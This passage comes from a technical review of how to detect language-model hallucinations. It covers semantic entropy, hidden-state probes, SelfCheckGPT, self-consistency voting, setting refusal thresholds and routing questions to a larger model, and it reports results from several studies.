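1. generated a greedy answer to each question and stored a hidden state;
2. sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their discrete semantic entropy;
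3. split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the point that made each group as uniform as possible;
4. fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

The training labels come from disagreement among the model's sampled answers, so training does not require correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs one hidden state per question. It can use the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, with only slightly worse results. On 2023 and 2024 models, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95.

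Some of that success may come from shortcuts. On BioASQ, for example, a probe can do well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. A second experiment gives better evidence that probes track uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues added to each TriviaQA question a passage containing its answer. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell, although the probe's training data included no prompts with passages.

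When the test questions resembled the training questions, the probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On new question sets, they outperformed the correctness probes by 2 to 11 points of AUROC, depending on the model. They did not match semantic entropy computed from samples. A probe is therefore a good first filter for a system with many users, because the system can then resample only for the questions the probe flags. Later work extends probes to long texts. For example, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) does this and uses semantic entropy as one of its baselines.

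*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) groups tokens instead of answers. Suppose a model gives "TV" a probability of 0.5 as the next token and "television" 0.4. The probability of the chosen token alone makes the model look undecided, but the two tokens mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9. The method groups the vocabulary by embedding in advance, adds up the probabilities of equivalent tokens at each step and multiplies the sums across steps. The uncertainty is 1 minus that product.

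Across six open models and three question sets, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. The probability of the answer without grouping scored 0.01 to 0.06 lower, so a single probability is a fairly good signal for short answers. The method added 98% less time than an earlier single-answer method that calls an entailment model.

Both substitutes need access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model. The probe predicts whether samples would disagree, while token clustering measures confidence in one particular answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence by using the token probabilities of the samples already drawn for semantic entropy. Errors that a model repeats with confidence remain hard to detect.

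### Settings that change what is measured

A sampling filter keeps some meanings out of the sample. Suppose four meanings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.11 and 0.09, and each begins with a different token. Their entropy is 1.09. With top-p at 0.9, the decoder drops the fourth, and the entropy of the other three is 0.86. The fourth would not appear even in a thousand answers. The Good-Turing estimate would not show that it is missing either, since it only estimates coverage of the filtered distribution.

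Farquhar and colleagues used such filters and report that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. McCabe and colleagues used none. Both approaches can rank questions well, but entropies from the two studies are not comparable. Some methods deliberately change the distribution, such as one described by Liang and colleagues that steers a model towards answers with different meanings. This can find rare meanings with fewer samples, but the tester must correct for the steering, because plain counts would exaggerate how common those meanings are.

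Caching can make the entropy meaningless. If an application stores whole answers and returns the stored text when a question is repeated, ten requests produce one answer ten times and the entropy is 0. Storing only the model's processing of the prompt saves time and does not affect sampling. A fixed random seed has much the same effect as storing whole answers. An easy check is to request a 300-word story ten times. Independent samples of that length are almost never identical, so ten identical stories point to a cache or a fixed seed.

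Models that reason before answering need more care. Such a model first writes a reasoning trace r, often a long one, and then an answer a. The probability of the answer is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

with the sum over all possible traces. By the end of a trace, the model has usually settled on an answer. Six traces might lead to 1887 and four to 1889, and in each case the final tokens could have a probability of 0.99. Anyone who looked only at those tokens would conclude that the model was nearly certain. Someone who kept one trace and resampled only the last line would get the same year almost every time. The disagreement appears only if the model reasons afresh for each sample.

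*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) samples several reasoning paths per question, puts the final answers into a standard form, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy from the group sizes. If the entropy is low, the method uses the majority answer and a path that led to it as training data. Counting answers suits this case better than weighting them by probability, because the probability of a whole trace depends mostly on the wording of the reasoning, and the probability of the last line leaves out the uncertainty about how the reasoning would go. Counting also works when a service hides the trace but shows the final answer, though the tester still pays for ten traces.

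## How well disagreement exposes invented facts

Resampling to check for errors is worth the extra computation only if a model's answers disagree more when they are wrong. On short factual questions they usually do, but how well disagreement predicts error depends heavily on the model, the task and how the answers are compared. Long answers need extra steps before they can be checked this way.

### The test in *Nature*

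Farquhar and colleagues published the founding experiment in *Nature* in 2024. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and primary-school maths problems (SVAMP). Six open models answered them in single sentences: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. GPT-4 graded one low-temperature answer per question against a reference answer. Each detection method then ranked the questions by how likely that graded answer was to be wrong.

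The table gives the average AUROC over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Labelled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | Ten answers, not grouped | None | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | The model's final hidden state | A training set | 0.687 |

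Plain entropy is calculated over strings. It uses the same samples as semantic entropy, so the gain of 0.10 comes from grouping those samples by meaning.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the model to evaluate its own answer. The prompt starts with solved examples, including the correct verdicts, to demonstrate the task. It then lists the sampled answers as brainstormed ideas, adds the model's most probable answer and asks whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability the model gives to "a".

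Embedding regression is a logistic regression that predicts from the model's hidden state whether its answer is right. It must be trained on questions with known answers, and it did worse when these came from a different dataset than the test questions. This is a serious problem in practice, because users ask questions unlike those used in training.

Semantic entropy's average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

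The 0.790 probably understates how well the method finds confabulations specifically, because the grading counted every wrong answer as an error, including those a model repeats in every sample. The researchers also withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Without its passage, a SQuAD question may not make clear what it refers to, and some of the disagreement may come from that ambiguity.

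Raveendran and colleagues later ran semantic entropy on the same five question sets with Falcon 7B, one of the original six models. The AUROC averaged 0.74 but varied widely between sets, from 0.67 on SQuAD to 0.83 on BioASQ. The discrete version, which only counts answers, had an AUROC within 0.013 of these results on every set.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accurate a model becomes when it refuses to answer the questions with the highest entropy. In the five-question example from the first section, the model got three right, for an accuracy of 60%. Refusing the question with the highest entropy removes a wrong answer and raises accuracy to 75%. Refusing the next removes a right answer and lowers accuracy to 67%. A third refusal removes the other wrong answer, leaving two right answers and an accuracy of 100%.

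The area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) was also higher for semantic entropy than for the other methods. It shows how much users would gain from refusals, which AUROC does not, but it also depends on the model's accuracy without refusals. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly would score about 0.95 even if the signal were worthless, so AURAC is useful for comparing methods on one model but misleading for comparing models.

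### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography makes dozens of claims, so a model that writes a person's biography twice may describe their family in one version and their career in the other. The two passages differ in meaning without disagreeing. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help, even though a sentence usually makes only one claim, because the model may write about a different subject each time.

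Farquhar and colleagues got round this by turning each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the tester computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim.
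5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The prompt in step 2 forbids the question-writer to use specific facts from the claim, because a question could otherwise give away the date it was meant to test. Including the claim in step 4 matters when the new answers agree with each other but not with the claim. If a biography gives 1962 and all three new answers are 1958, the entropy is 0.56, but it would be 0 if calculated from the new answers alone.

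Suppose an invented biography of a violinist states that she joined an orchestra in 1962. Asked when she joined, the model answers 1962, 1958 and 1965. Together with the original claim, these dates form groups of two, one and one, which gives an entropy of 1.04. Asked what she joined after leaving the conservatoire, the model answers "the orchestra" every time, which gives an entropy of 0. With only these two questions, the claim would score the average, 0.52. The varying dates suggest that 1962 is invented, but the second question doesn't test the date, and including it halves the score. Farquhar and colleagues name badly targeted questions as the main source of error in the procedure.

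Researchers tested semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers marked 45 of them as false by hand. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than two alternatives, an adapted P(True) and a plain question to the model about whether the claim was likely to be true. It also gave the highest accuracy when the system refused up to about a fifth of the claims. When the system refused more, P(True) was slightly more accurate.

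This is a small test. Claims about one person are likely to be right or wrong together, so 150 claims from 21 biographies carry less information than 150 unrelated ones. The method also requires generating many answers. Six questions per claim, with three answers each, come to 2,700 short answers, or about 130 per biography.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, resamples the whole answer several times instead of using questions, and checks each sentence of the original against every resample. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that uses a language model as the checker. The checker receives one sentence and one resample and is asked whether the resample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the resamples. Other versions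 compare words or embeddings, or use an entailment model.

SelfCheckGPT checks every sentence against the same resamples, so a longer text needs more checks but no extra questions. But this makes it hard to distinguish a false detail from one that the model seldom mentions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a hybrid method with a different weakness. It sorts 25 resamples by whether they support, contradict or ignore a claim, then computes the entropy over those three groups. The table shows both scores for the sentence about the violinist, using ten made-up resamples.

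| The ten resamples | SelfCheckGPT | Entropy over the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All give 1962 | 0 | 0 |
| All leave out the date | 1 | 0 |
| All give another date | 1 | 0 |
| Five give 1962, five another date | 0.5 | 0.69 |

SelfCheckGPT would flag the date in the second row even if it were true. The hybrid would fail to flag the date in the third row, where every resample contradicts it. Asking for the date directly, as the claim-by-claim method does, avoids both problems, provided the question is the right one.

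The usual test for SelfCheckGPT is a set of 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3.5. People labelled the 1,908 sentences in these passages and found 73% at least partly inaccurate. Researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks the sentences it is looking for above the others. Random guessing scores about 73 for finding inaccurate sentences and 27 for finding accurate ones, matching their percentages in the set. Muhammed and colleagues measured 93.4 and 67.1 for SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5 as the checker, both well above guessing.

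Muhammed and colleagues then tried it on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. It scored 95.7 for finding faulty solutions and 57.0 for finding sound ones. They conclude that such detectors catch mathematical errors well but struggle to recognise correct work. The first claim is too generous. Since 86% of GPT-4o's solutions were faulty, guessing would score about 86 and 14. The version of SelfCheckGPT that compares words scored 85.7 and 14.9, no better than guessing.

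There is no direct comparison between SelfCheckGPT and the claim-by-claim method in the *Nature* study. In that study's "self-check" baseline, the model is simply asked whether a claim is likely to be true, with no resamples, so the baseline's poor results don't count against SelfCheckGPT. For a text with a few claims that matter, such as doses or dates, the targeted questions seem worth the extra work, while SelfCheckGPT is more practical for screening a long text. Some later methods also work claim by claim. One in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from all the resamples, links each to the resamples that support it and scores it by how central it is in the resulting graph.

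### Results on newer models

Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat on newer models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 from four models released in 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.76 on BioASQ and 0.70 on a set of medical exam questions, which the models answered correctly less than a quarter of the time. On TriviaQA, it ranged from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B. So the original finding holds up on the kind of question it came from.

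*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, reports much less favourable results. It compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with five samples per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table shows the AUROC of five of the detectors, averaged over eight sets of questions.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
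| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy ranked last of the five methods on every model, and a single answer's token probabilities beat it with a fraction of the computation. The trained classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled questions from the same sets it was tested on. The model's own verdict, which used no labelled questions, is a simpler relative of P(True) without the brainstormed answers. Its lead on the Qwen3 models is consistent with the suspicion that this approach would work better on newer models. But it was less reliable when the Qwen3 models wrote answers from retrieved documents, scoring only 0.57 and 0.54, below semantic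 entropy's 0.61 and 0.58.

The mix of tasks probably explains much of the gap between this benchmark and the *Nature* study. The benchmark includes multiple-choice questions, questions about a supplied passage, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions that a model is likely to repeat. How the answers are compared may also matter. On maths problems, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62 in the benchmark. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, from October 2026, reports 0.87 on GSM8K, one of the two maths sets that Li and colleagues used.

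That study grouped only the final answers, after first grouping the full texts and getting bad results even on a simple question about the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, so strict entailment put them in separate clusters and the entropy was near its maximum. If the maths scores in the benchmark come from comparing whole worked solutions, they would have the same problem.

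The form of the answer may matter even for a single model, because samples can diverge at many points in a worked solution but at only one in a one-letter answer. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B on five sets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The model's accuracy was between 40% and 65%, but its samples nearly always agreed, so entropy didn't help detect its errors. The October study's 0.87 came from the same model, also at a temperature of 0.7, but on the worked solutions of GSM8K.

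Two other results from 2026 are unfavourable. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.60 and stand-ins for SelfCheckGPT scored 0.58, compared with 0.82 for the best run of a detector that combines 31 measurements. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 600 responses and found that semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Cherif attributes this to small models converging on popular misconceptions but wording their correct answers in varied ways.

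Cherif reversed the semantic entropy scores before reporting them, which makes the result look more uniform than it was. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B on TruthfulQA was 0.31 after the reversal and would have been 0.69 without it, so the original direction was right for that model. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, so all of these figures rest on only a handful of right answers.

Language seems to be less of an obstacle to detecting invented facts than expected. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compared English with German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training data, but the detectors' performance often fell several times less. Detectors that use the model's internal state did better than semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT.

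Most of these tests use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, so they are good evidence about models a company might run on its own hardware but weak evidence about the largest commercial ones.

### Passing a question to a stronger model

When entropy is high, a system can pass the question to a larger model instead of refusing to answer. The October study, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measures how well entropy selects the questions to pass on. Gemma 3 1B answered 250 GSM8K problems ten times each, with Gemma 3 12B as the larger model. Entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.87, but its AUROC for predicting whether the larger model would correct them was only 0.73. Both models failed on 43% of the problems, and passing those on costs money without producing a correct answer.

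Even so, using entropy to choose which problems to pass to the large model improved accuracy. The small model alone got 37% right and the large one 48%. Passing the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave 53%, compared with 44% when the same number were chosen at random. The combination beat the large model alone because the small one was sometimes right where the large one was wrong.

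With ten samples per problem, the system used more compute than sending every problem to the large model. By parameter count, one answer from the large model takes about as much compute as twelve from the small one. If one small-model answer is one unit, ten samples plus the large model for 56% of problems come to 16.7 units per problem, against 12 for the large model alone. With five samples, the system used less compute than the large model alone, at equal or better accuracy, and the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was practically the same as with ten. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.79.

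The study's most useful contribution is to test whether a simple measure of question difficulty predicts errors as well as semantic entropy does, a check that other work on such systems seems to have left out. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy computed from ten samples predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A rule that only counts the digits and operations in the question did about as well, scoring 0.84 and 0.83 without running any model. On GSM8K, a difficulty score based on the length of the reference solution reached only 0.65. Researchers who report a high AUROC should also report how well errors can be predicted from the question alone.

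### Setting a threshold for refusal

To decide when a system should refuse, an operator needs labelled questions similar to the ones users will ask. The operator grades the model's answers, computes an entropy for each question and tries different thresholds above which the system would refuse. Phillips and colleagues pick the highest threshold that keeps the share of wrong answers among those given within a target. The share of questions the system still answers is its *coverage*.

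The figures below are invented. They describe 200 questions with ten samples each, of which the model gets 140 right.

| Answer if entropy is at most | Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Accuracy | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 45% | 7 | 92% | 57 |
| 0.35 | 120 | 60% | 13 | 89% | 33 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 75% | 25 | 83% | 15 |
| 1.10 | 175 | 88% | 40 | 77% | 5 |
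| No limit | 200 | 100% | 60 | 70% | 0 |

A threshold of 0.35 allows one answer in ten to differ from the rest. If at most 20% of the answers given may be wrong, the rule selects a threshold of 0.70, where the observed error rate is 17%. If the limit is 10%, only a threshold of 0 meets it, and the system refuses more than half the questions. No threshold meets a limit of 5%, because even when all ten samples agree, 7 of the 90 answers are wrong.

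The last column matters when refusals do harm. The best threshold in the table is 0.35 if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as withholding a right one, and 0 if it does five times as much.

These error rates are estimates. The 25 wrong answers out of 150 at 0.70 give a 95% interval of about 12% to 23%, so the true rate could exceed the 20% limit. At 0.35, the interval ends at about 18%. An operator who needs some assurance of staying under 20% should choose 0.35 and accept the lower coverage, or label more questions. Mudgal used only 15 labelled examples per dataset and set the threshold at the average entropy of the correctly answered ones. This method is quick, but it doesn't target a specific error rate, and one unusual example can shift the threshold a lot.

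Thresholds chosen to meet a target error rate can miss it badly on new questions. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds using 150 questions per model and dataset, with targets from 5% to 30%, and tested them on 150 others. On TriviaQA, the error rate missed the target by about 4 percentage points on average for three of the models, but by more than 21 for Gemma 3 4B. On BioASQ, Ministral 8B couldn't get its error rate below 15% using entropy alone unless it refused nearly every question.

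To address this, they combine entropy with a classifier trained to predict from the hidden state whether the answer will be right. They report that this generally helps, and for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA it raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91. But in their full results for semantic entropy, the combination raised the AUROC for only five of the 12 pairs of model and dataset and lowered it for the other seven. These mixed results are a reason for operators to test the combination on their own labelled questions before adopting it.

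Any change to the model, the sampling settings or the judge requires a new threshold. The error rate can also change when users ask different questions, even if the entropies stay the same. Grading a small random sample of each month's answers would show whether the system still meets its target.

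## Choosing one answer by majority vote

A system that has sampled ten answers to measure their entropy can also use them to choose which answer to give. The simplest method is to choose the most common final answer.

### Many lines of reasoning, one answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for multi-step problems. The prompt contains worked examples, so the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model produces many solutions at a temperature above 0. A small program extracts only the final answer from each solution and counts the votes.

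One example from Wang and colleagues asks how far Henry cycled between two stops on a 60-mile trip, if he stopped after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, ignored the second stop and answered 40. One of its samples subtracted both end stretches, 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Correct solutions to this problem can use different steps but must reach the same answer. Wang and colleagues expected wrong solutions to agree less often than right ones, because reasoning can fail in many ways.

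On GSM8K, the primary-school maths problems from the previous section, PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 samples. Voting cut its errors by 41%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which usually bring most of the gain.

A plain count of the votes seems to be enough. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the length-normalised probability of its solution, accuracy was 74.1%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight open models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat the plain vote, and the weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

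### What voting adds to reasoning models

The PaLM result comes from an older model, and current models make few errors on easy questions that voting could correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with one solution per problem and 99.6% with 15. The 1.6-point gain took about 15 times as many tokens. Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so this is only a rough test of voting.

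Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four models that answer without a separate reasoning trace. Going from one sample to a vote over eight added 1.1 percentage points on MATH-500 for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. The reasoning models gained less because they already scored about 95% with one sample and had far fewer errors to correct. Voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

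Voting has more room to improve accuracy on harder questions, but it achieves only part of the possible gain. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, while at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. In 57% of the wrong votes, no sample had the correct answer, so no method of choosing among the samples could have helped. The reasoning models in these two studies have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the gain from voting could be quite different for the largest commercial models.

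### Why a plurality can be enough

"Majority vote" is a loose name, because the winner needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 35% of the time and each of thirteen wrong answers 5% of the time. Among 40 samples, the right answer gets about 14 votes and each wrong one about two, so the vote is right more than 99% of the time even though nearly two-thirds of individual samples are wrong.

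Now suppose that each sample has a 35% chance of giving the right answer and a 45% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. Over 40 samples, the wrong answer gets about 18 votes and the right answer about 14. The vote is then right only about 24% of the time, and a vote over 400 samples only about 1% of the time. Adding samples lowers accuracy here because it makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which is wrong.

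List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved the general result for human voters. If people vote independently and each is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the chance that the right option wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Their calculations give the chance of an outright win:

| Right option | Wrong options | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes |
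|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 26% | 25%, 25%, 24% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The reliability of a majority vote depends more on the top answer's lead over the runner-up than on its share of the votes. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for language models in which the number of samples that guarantees a reliable vote grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead quadruples that number.

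Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems but had more than half the samples on only 20%, so most of the vote's successes came from a plurality rather than a majority. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) with fixed numbers of right and wrong responses, expected voting accuracy is 20.5% if all 12 wrong responses agree and 97.8% if they all differ.

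The same arithmetic explains how voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models, neither trained for reasoning, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the questions where voting helped were fewer but gained more. If the right answer has a 20% share of the samples and another answer leads, voting can lower the chance of a right answer by up to 20 points. If the right answer leads with 40%, voting can raise that chance by up to 60 points.

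### How grouping changes the vote

Suppose ten samples answer the BSkyB question with "1998" three times, "1 October 1998" three times and "1999" four times. If the tester counts exact strings, the wrong answer, "1999", wins with four votes. Merging the answers that name the same year makes 1998 the winner, six to four.

Granularity also affects the value of semantic entropy, but in majority voting it can change the answer that the user reads. After merging, the system also has to choose a wording. Six samples support the year and only three support the day, so "1998" is the safer reply.

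1/√3 and √3/3 are different strings for the same number. Symbolic algebra software can check whether two such expressions are equal, but Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* reports that comparing every pair this way was sometimes slower than generating the answers. The method it describes instead converts each answer to a standard form and counts how often each form appears.

Merging answers too freely can also make the wrong one win. In the example from the earlier section on grouping, four of the ten samples answered "1 October 1998", four answered "1998" and two answered "5 May 1998". If a May answer comes first, the greedy algorithm groups all the "1998" answers with it, and May wins by six votes to four even though only two samples gave that date. Setting the "1998" answers aside lets October win by four votes to two.

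### Voting on free-form answers

Majority voting works only when a program can extract and compare the answers, which rules out summaries and most explanations. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replaced the count with one more call to the model. Their method, Universal Self-Consistency, puts all the sampled responses into a single prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. If the responses are lists and no two match exactly, the model can still choose the list whose items appear most often in the others.

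With eight samples from PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model, the method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for ordinary voting and 85.7% for greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, where ordinary voting doesn't apply because the answers are free text, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt contained 16 responses, perhaps because the model handled the long prompt badly or miscounted.

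*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) compares responses by their embeddings. To make each embedding, the method adds six special "summary" tokens to the end of the response and averages the model's hidden states at those tokens. Training adjusts only the summary tokens, so that responses with the same final answer get similar embeddings and responses with different answers get dissimilar ones. The system then returns the response most similar to the others, giving extra weight to close matches.

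The table gives average accuracy on six short-answer benchmarks, with ten samples per question.

| Model | One sample | Exact-match vote | Universal | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

For short answers, then, neither method has a real advantage over extracting the answers and counting them. On long answers, Latent Self-Consistency beat Universal Self-Consistency by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on average, but it added at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for Universal Self-Consistency.

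Oh and Lee also measured how often each method picked a response from the largest group. On short answers, Latent Self-Consistency did so 98% of the time and Universal Self-Consistency 88%. The 88% is weaker than it looks, because a response picked at random often belongs to the largest group. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, Universal Self-Consistency picked from the largest group 86% of the time and random choice 84%, so small models seem to be poor at identifying the most common answer.

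A method can pick the largest group of matching answers less often and still give better answers. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.3 70B, Latent Self-Consistency picked the majority more often than Universal Self-Consistency but gave truthful answers 48.8% of the time, compared with 50.6%. Chen and colleagues improved their summaries by asking for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one. A model that reads all the candidates may therefore be judging quality as well as agreement, so its choice is weaker evidence of agreement than a count of matching answers.

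Latent Self-Consistency needs access to the model's internals and some training, so Universal Self-Consistency with about eight samples is the practical choice for long answers on a closed service.

### An answer or a warning

A majority vote always returns an answer, however little support it has, while high entropy is only a warning that the answer may be wrong. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) gives an example from a 2026 mathematics competition in which 12 of 16 samples answered 1 and the other four gave the correct answer, 396, so the vote returned the wrong answer. The entropy of those samples is 0.56, so a system with a strict entropy threshold would have declined to answer.

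A low share of votes for the winning answer is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the winner's share correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K. But the winner's share, its lead over the runner-up and the entropy of the votes can rank the same sets of answers differently, as three invented sets of ten answers illustrate.

| Votes per answer | Winner's share | Lead | Entropy |
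|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 40% | 1 | 1.09 |
| 4, then six answers with 1 each | 40% | 3 | 1.75 |
| 2, then eight answers with 1 each | 20% | 1 | 2.16 |

The second row has higher entropy than the first, but its winning answer is safer because no other answer has nearly as many votes. The lead over the runner-up is a better guide than entropy to whether ten new samples would produce the same winner. Entropy is more useful for judging whether the model has learned the answer at all.

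Majority voting and entropy are both worth using when a question has one correct answer and the system is already drawing several samples. The vote picks the answer, and the entropy of the same samples determines whether the user sees it. The operator has to set the refusal threshold using the accuracy of the voted answers, because the experiments in the previous section mostly graded a separate answer.

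Agreement among the first samples can also reduce how many are needed. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least 75% of them agree on it, and otherwise votes over 64. The rule used an average of 40 to 46 samples per question, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always using 64.

When the samples disagree, another kind of check may help more than extra votes. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the problem and replaced the majority answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Using eight more lines of reasoning from the same model instead of programs, under the same rule, changed very few votes. Neither a vote nor low entropy protects against an error that the model repeats in most samples, or one that several models share, which is the subject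 of the next section.

### Prompts with many good answers

Wang and colleagues limit self-consistency to problems whose answer comes from a fixed set. That condition is too loose because it includes coin flips, where voting makes a model's slight bias much worse. If a model answers "heads" 55% of the time, a majority vote over 101 samples returns "heads" about 84% of the time.

On open-ended requests, voting removes variety that users want. Suppose a model suggests "Smudge" for 30% of grey cats and divides the rest among twenty other names. A vote over 40 samples would give nearly all owners "Smudge", although it is no better than the other names, which 70% of owners would get without a vote. Universal Self-Consistency has a similar effect on stories, because the story most consistent with the others is likely to be the least distinctive.

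If a question has two readings, a majority vote returns the answer to the more common reading and discards the other answer. If six samples name Mexico as the largest Spanish-speaking country (by population) and four name Argentina (by area), the user should see both answers.

With mixed prompts, the vote can be limited to the fixed parts. For the story set in the Great Fire of London, a system could extract the date of the outbreak from each sample, vote on the date, and then pick at random among the stories that give the winning date.

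## Why agreement between samples does not make an answer true

Suppose a model has learned the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer a probability of 99%. Ten samples will then all name Sydney about 90% of the time. When they do, the semantic entropy of the samples is 0, and the answer passes even the strictest entropy threshold. Drawing another ninety samples would not help, because they come from the same distribution.

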